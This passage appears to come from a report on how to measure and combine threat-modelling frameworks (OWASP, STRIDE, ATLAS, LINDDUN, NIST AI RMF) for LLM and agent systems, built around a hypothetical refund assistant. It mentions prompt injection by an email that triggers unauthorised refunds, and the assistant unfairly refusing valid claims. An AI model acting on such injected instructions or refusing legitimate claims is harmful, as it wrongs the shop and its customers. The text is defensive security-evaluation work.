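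coverage = threats on the list that the framework addresses / all threats on the list

OWASP's list covers six of the eight threats in the register, or 75%. That figure depends on the register as much as on OWASP's list. If the shop added a ninth row for the assistant refusing valid claims in poor English, a threat that appears in none of the 15 findings, OWASP's coverage would fall to 67% even though its list hadn't changed.

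### What a second framework adds

A team that already uses OWASP's list should choose its next framework by the rows it would add, as in this table.

| Framework | Rows with its labels | Coverage alone | Row it adds to OWASP's | Coverage with OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A, B, E, G | 50% | E. False policy | 87.5% |
| ATLAS | A, B, C, E | 50% | E. False policy | 87.5% |
| LINDDUN | H | 12.5% | H. Too much data sent to the provider | 87.5% |

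LINDDUN covers a quarter as many rows of the register as STRIDE but adds just as many new ones. Once the shop has added STRIDE, ATLAS adds no new rows, while LINDDUN brings the total to 100%. The four frameworks together were bound to reach 100%, because the analysts built the register from their findings, so it can't contain a threat that all four missed.

The result also depends on what counts as addressing a threat. OWASP's label on row D, the repeated £29 claims, names only a cause of the threat, so a stricter analyst would give OWASP five rows instead of six. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a set of test attacks called ACE with 25 OWASP categories, and counts a category as represented if ACE includes at least one attack of that kind. ACE represents 11 categories (44%), or 14 (56%) if the three it partly covers are included. Neither figure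 shows how many variants of each attack ACE includes.

A framework can achieve high coverage by listing many trivial threats, so high coverage alone doesn't make it useful. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study, one that considers risk first and one that leaves it until last. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner, and both groups found high-priority threats at about the same rate. A simple count of threats would not have shown the difference in priority.

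Coverage is different from the share of real threats that a team finds. A framework can address a threat that its users overlook, and nobody has a complete list of the real threats to any system.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, used a much longer list, of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They scored 16 frameworks on each threat, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of threats on which it scored 2 or 3.

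OWASP's agentic work covered the most items, 126 (65.3%), followed by ATLAS with 102 (52.8%) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) with 94 (48.7%). Guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit covered the fewest, at 6.2%.

OWASP's score is for a set of five documents combined, so a team that uses only the agentic Top 10 can expect less coverage. Only 28 of OWASP's 126 items scored 3. The other 98 received indirect coverage, a rating that depends heavily on the scorer's judgement.

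Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, with prompts based on an 86-chapter description of agent systems. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the researchers organised the material into 193 items in nine categories. They describe the items as plausible attacks, not necessarily ones seen in practice. The 65.3% is therefore a share of threats that a model generated and a reviewer found credible.

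The prompts also required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already in NIST's publications. This should have lowered the AI RMF's score, yet it was still nearly 50%. One reason may be that Nguyen and colleagues discuss the AI RMF together with AI 100-2, NIST's attack taxonomy, and credit the AI RMF with the taxonomy's entries on poisoning and injection. Another is that general advice to monitor a system or assign responsibility can score a 2 on many specific threats.

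*MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to the Model Context Protocol, rates the AI RMF's coverage "None" because the AI RMF does not list operational threats. The two results are compatible, since the AI RMF can give an organisation useful management advice without giving analysts a list of things that could go wrong.

A framework's score also depends on how Nguyen and colleagues divided the threats. Their list has 34 items on non-determinism (the same input producing different behaviour) and only seven on injection, so a framework that fully covered injection and nothing else would score less than 4%. That score would be a poor guide to the framework's value for the refund assistant, where one injected email can trigger three refunds.

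Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category. That can't be right, because OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list and so must cover more than half of at least one category. They may have meant the averages across all 16 frameworks, which are low in every category.

### Whether the scores can be combined

Together, OWASP's agentic work and ATLAS cover between 65.3% and 97.4% of the list. Their separate percentages don't allow a more exact figure. The lower limit is 126 items, which assumes that OWASP covers everything ATLAS covers. The upper limit is 188 items, because all 16 frameworks scored 1 on the other five. The pair could reach that limit, since their separate totals add up to 228.

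| Added to OWASP's agentic work | Its own coverage | Lowest combined coverage | Highest combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 65.3% | 97.4% |
| NIST AI RMF | 48.7% | 65.3% | 97.4% |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 6.2% | 65.3% | 71.5% |

A team can't use these totals to choose between ATLAS and the AI RMF, because both have the same range. The totals do show that the Defense Innovation Unit guidelines could add at most 12 items.

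Someone could get a single figure for OWASP and ATLAS by multiplying the shares they miss:

1 − (1 − 0.653) × (1 − 0.528) = 0.836

But this assumes that the two frameworks miss threats independently. Their compilers read much of the same research and probably overlook some of the same threats, which would make the true figure lower. If MITRE had instead concentrated on the gaps in OWASP's work, the true figure would be higher.

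The category averages weakly suggest that ATLAS adds coverage beyond OWASP's. ATLAS has the highest average score for trust exploitation (2.09) and workflow architecture (2.06), while OWASP scores highest on identity, memory poisoning and the coupling of agents to tools. But a higher average could also come from better guidance on the same items. Measuring exactly how much ATLAS adds would require comparing the two frameworks' scores item by item.

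Together, the 16 frameworks cover 97.4% of the items, but a team would have to read all 16 to get that coverage, and for many items it would find only indirect guidance. One of the five uncovered items is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could be expected to address specifically.

### Three methods on one email system

A framework's text may cover a threat that its users never find, so it is more informative to apply a method to a real system. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, did this with three methods that they chose after screening 337 papers:

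- **The AI-as-a-Service framework (AIaaS)** groups a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives STRIDE-based threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is a tool that adds AI-specific assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to a data-flow diagram. It then helps the analyst build attack graphs, using ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange as sources.

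The system belonged to a small company and resembles the refund assistant. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, combines them with stored records, and writes market reports using a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure. The researchers analysed only four processes that involve the model, along with the data flows in and out of them. They then matched each threat to OWASP's 2025 LLM list. The table shows where each method found threats.

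| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
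| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

The researchers marked the tenth risk, vector and embedding weaknesses, as not applicable. Of the other nine, AIaaS covers three (33%), while ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI cover four each (44%). All three together also cover four, so a team using ADMIn would have gained no new category by adding the other two.

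The combination does slightly better when we count places in the diagram instead of categories. ThreatFinderAI links risks to 21 places, ADMIn to 18 and AIaaS to 15, and together they cover 25. The four places ThreatFinderAI misses are the processes that the other methods list under poisoning. But ThreatFinderAI uses its own kind of diagram, and the researchers had to translate its results back, which may explain some of the difference.

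The empty rows are harder to interpret than the full ones. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a category only when the match was clear, which is sensible but can make coverage look too low. For example, a STRIDE analyst might record an unauthorised refund as elevation of privilege, and a cautious researcher might not count that as excessive agency. The study also had no independent record of the system's flaws, so an empty cell could mean that the method missed a threat or that the system didn't have it.

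### Supply chains and people

The supply-chain gap is the most convincing of the empty rows, because the company clearly depends on someone else's model and software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues explain that none of the methods lets analysts represent components such as third-party machine-learning libraries and container images, so nothing in the diagram prompts analysts to ask about them.

This gap is surprising for ThreatFinderAI because Nguyen and colleagues consider ATLAS the most comprehensive of their 16 frameworks on models and supply chains. A method can evidently draw on a catalogue without covering everything in it. A team that buys a tool because it "includes ATLAS" should check which threats the tool identifies.

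The researchers also found little on human-centred threats, such as developers relying too heavily on a model's output. They treat excessive agency as the closest OWASP category, but misinformation seems closer because it replaced OWASP's earlier entry on over-reliance. The choice makes no difference here because both rows are empty. The researchers recommend that future methods trace where a wrong output could travel, who should check it, and where that person might trust it too much. In the refund assistant, an analyst would trace the model's summary to the supervisor who approves refunds without reading the claim.

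### What the developers thought

Seven of the company's developers rated the methods on seven scales, including effort, usefulness and fit with their work. ThreatFinderAI came first on every scale, and the researchers suggest that its automation explains its good score for effort. AIaaS and ADMIn, which have no automated tool, scored about the same as each other for effort. All three methods scored lowest for finding threats that involve people.

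One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data was leaking through cloud services. When asked what would make them adopt a method, the developers named templates, short training sessions, clear ownership of tasks and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

These are expectations, because the developers had read a report on the methods but had not applied them. A tool may look easy in a report and still take days to set up. Before answering, the developers had also read in the report how well each method covered OWASP's list, so their low marks for human-centred threats don't independently confirm the empty rows in the table.

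### How much analysts miss with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) measured how many threats people find when they do the threat modelling themselves. In the main study, 41 master's students in ten teams applied STRIDE-per-element to a publishing system for online newspapers. A year later, another 16 students in four teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

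The researchers measured precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that the team found:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + overlooked)

| | Main study | Later repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Most of the threats the students reported were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of all the threats. They found 1.8 threats an hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing them up is included. They missed the most threats in denial of service, nearly three for every one they identified correctly. They also seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

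One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. They had chosen different parts of the system, which may explain some of the gap. Teams that spent more time did not tend to find more threats. The choice of framework may matter less than who uses it and how carefully.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a different experiment, which compared STRIDE-per-element with a version that examines interactions between elements. The replication, with 45 students, found no significant difference in speed or precision between the versions, but the results were too uncertain to establish that they are equally good. It did not measure recall, for which the original experiment had found a significant difference. The closest thing to a replication of the 0.36 is therefore Scandariato and colleagues'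 own repeat, which had only four teams.

The low recall limits how much a team gains by adding frameworks. If a framework covers 80% of the threats to the refund assistant and the team finds 36% of those, it finds about 29% of all the threats (0.80 × 0.36). Raising coverage to 90% with the same recall would increase that to 32%, while raising recall to 50% with the original framework would increase it to 40%. On these figures, the shop would gain more by finding more of the threats its current framework covers than by adding another framework.

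That calculation slightly understates the benefit of the second framework, because applying it also gives the team another chance to notice threats that both frameworks cover. This overlap adds nothing to coverage, but it can increase the number of threats found. Having a colleague repeat the STRIDE analysis would also give the team another chance to notice threats it had missed.

### Grading a method against its own sources

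Many of these measurements may be circular. ThreatFinderAI draws on one OWASP guide, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues graded it against another. If the people who compiled the two guides shared sources and opinions, a good score would partly show that the guides agree with each other. A threat that both guides omit would not affect the score, because it would appear neither in the method's findings nor in the list used to grade them.

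The problem extends beyond OWASP. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in STRIDE's own threat trees, so missing a failure like the kettle reply could not have lowered recall. The students probably found less than 36% of all the real threats. *MCP-38* compares other frameworks with its authors' own list, much as Shostack rated PHANTOM-B himself. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz credited their version of STRIDE with predicting an attack they already knew from the literature.

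The circularity objection is strongest against high scores. ThreatFinderAI covered only four of nine categories, no more than ADMIn, on a list that should have favoured it, so circularity can hardly explain the gaps. The objection does weaken the claim that ThreatFinderAI gives the broadest support, because a list from somebody else might change that ranking.

A familiar list can still be the right standard for some purposes. If a customer asks the shop to address every OWASP risk, the shop needs to know whether its method will identify them all. OWASP's 2026 list also takes some account of recorded incidents, although Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the 2025 edition. But the shop can't infer from a method's agreement with the list how many of the next year's problems the method would have predicted.

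### What a better test would use

To measure the frameworks' coverage, researchers could have teams write threat models of a working system and then compare them with evidence from people who had not seen them, particularly incidents that happen after the teams finish and flaws that an independent red team finds. Judges who don't know which framework each team used would decide whether its threat model had anticipated each problem.

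The test would also need a comparison group to measure the effect of combining frameworks. Suppose a red team finds 20 flaws in the refund assistant:

| Threat models | Flaws anticipated |
|---|---|
| One team using STRIDE | 9 |
| That team plus another team using STRIDE | 12 |
| That team plus another team using ATLAS | 14 |

Of the five flaws that ATLAS seems to add to the original nine, only two are a benefit of changing the framework. A second team using STRIDE would have added three, because more people would have been looking. Real experiments would need many teams, because the differences between the students' teams were much larger than two flaws.

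Both sources of evidence have biases. Chang and colleagues point out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. A test that used old incidents could favour it, since MITRE may have built some of its entries from them, so researchers should use only incidents that occurred after the release they are testing. Red teams can cause the same problem if they choose their attacks from ATLAS or OWASP's list, so it would be better to give them goals, such as obtaining a refund they are not due. Red teams would also tend to overlook accidents, so researchers would need to check a sample of ordinary cases for wrong answers and unfair refusals.

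Neither 2026 study included such a test. Nguyen and colleagues scored documents against a list of possible threats, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared findings with OWASP's categories. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened after OWASP published its agentic list, so researchers could use the break-in to test the list if they had threat models that people wrote with it before July. Fitting the events into categories afterwards shows only that suitable categories existed.

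The shop could collect this kind of evidence by dating each version of its register. After each incident, it could check whether an earlier version listed the threat and, if so, which framework the entry came from. A handful of incidents would not be enough to rank the frameworks, but three unexpected problems with the courier's software would be a good reason to add a supply-chain list.
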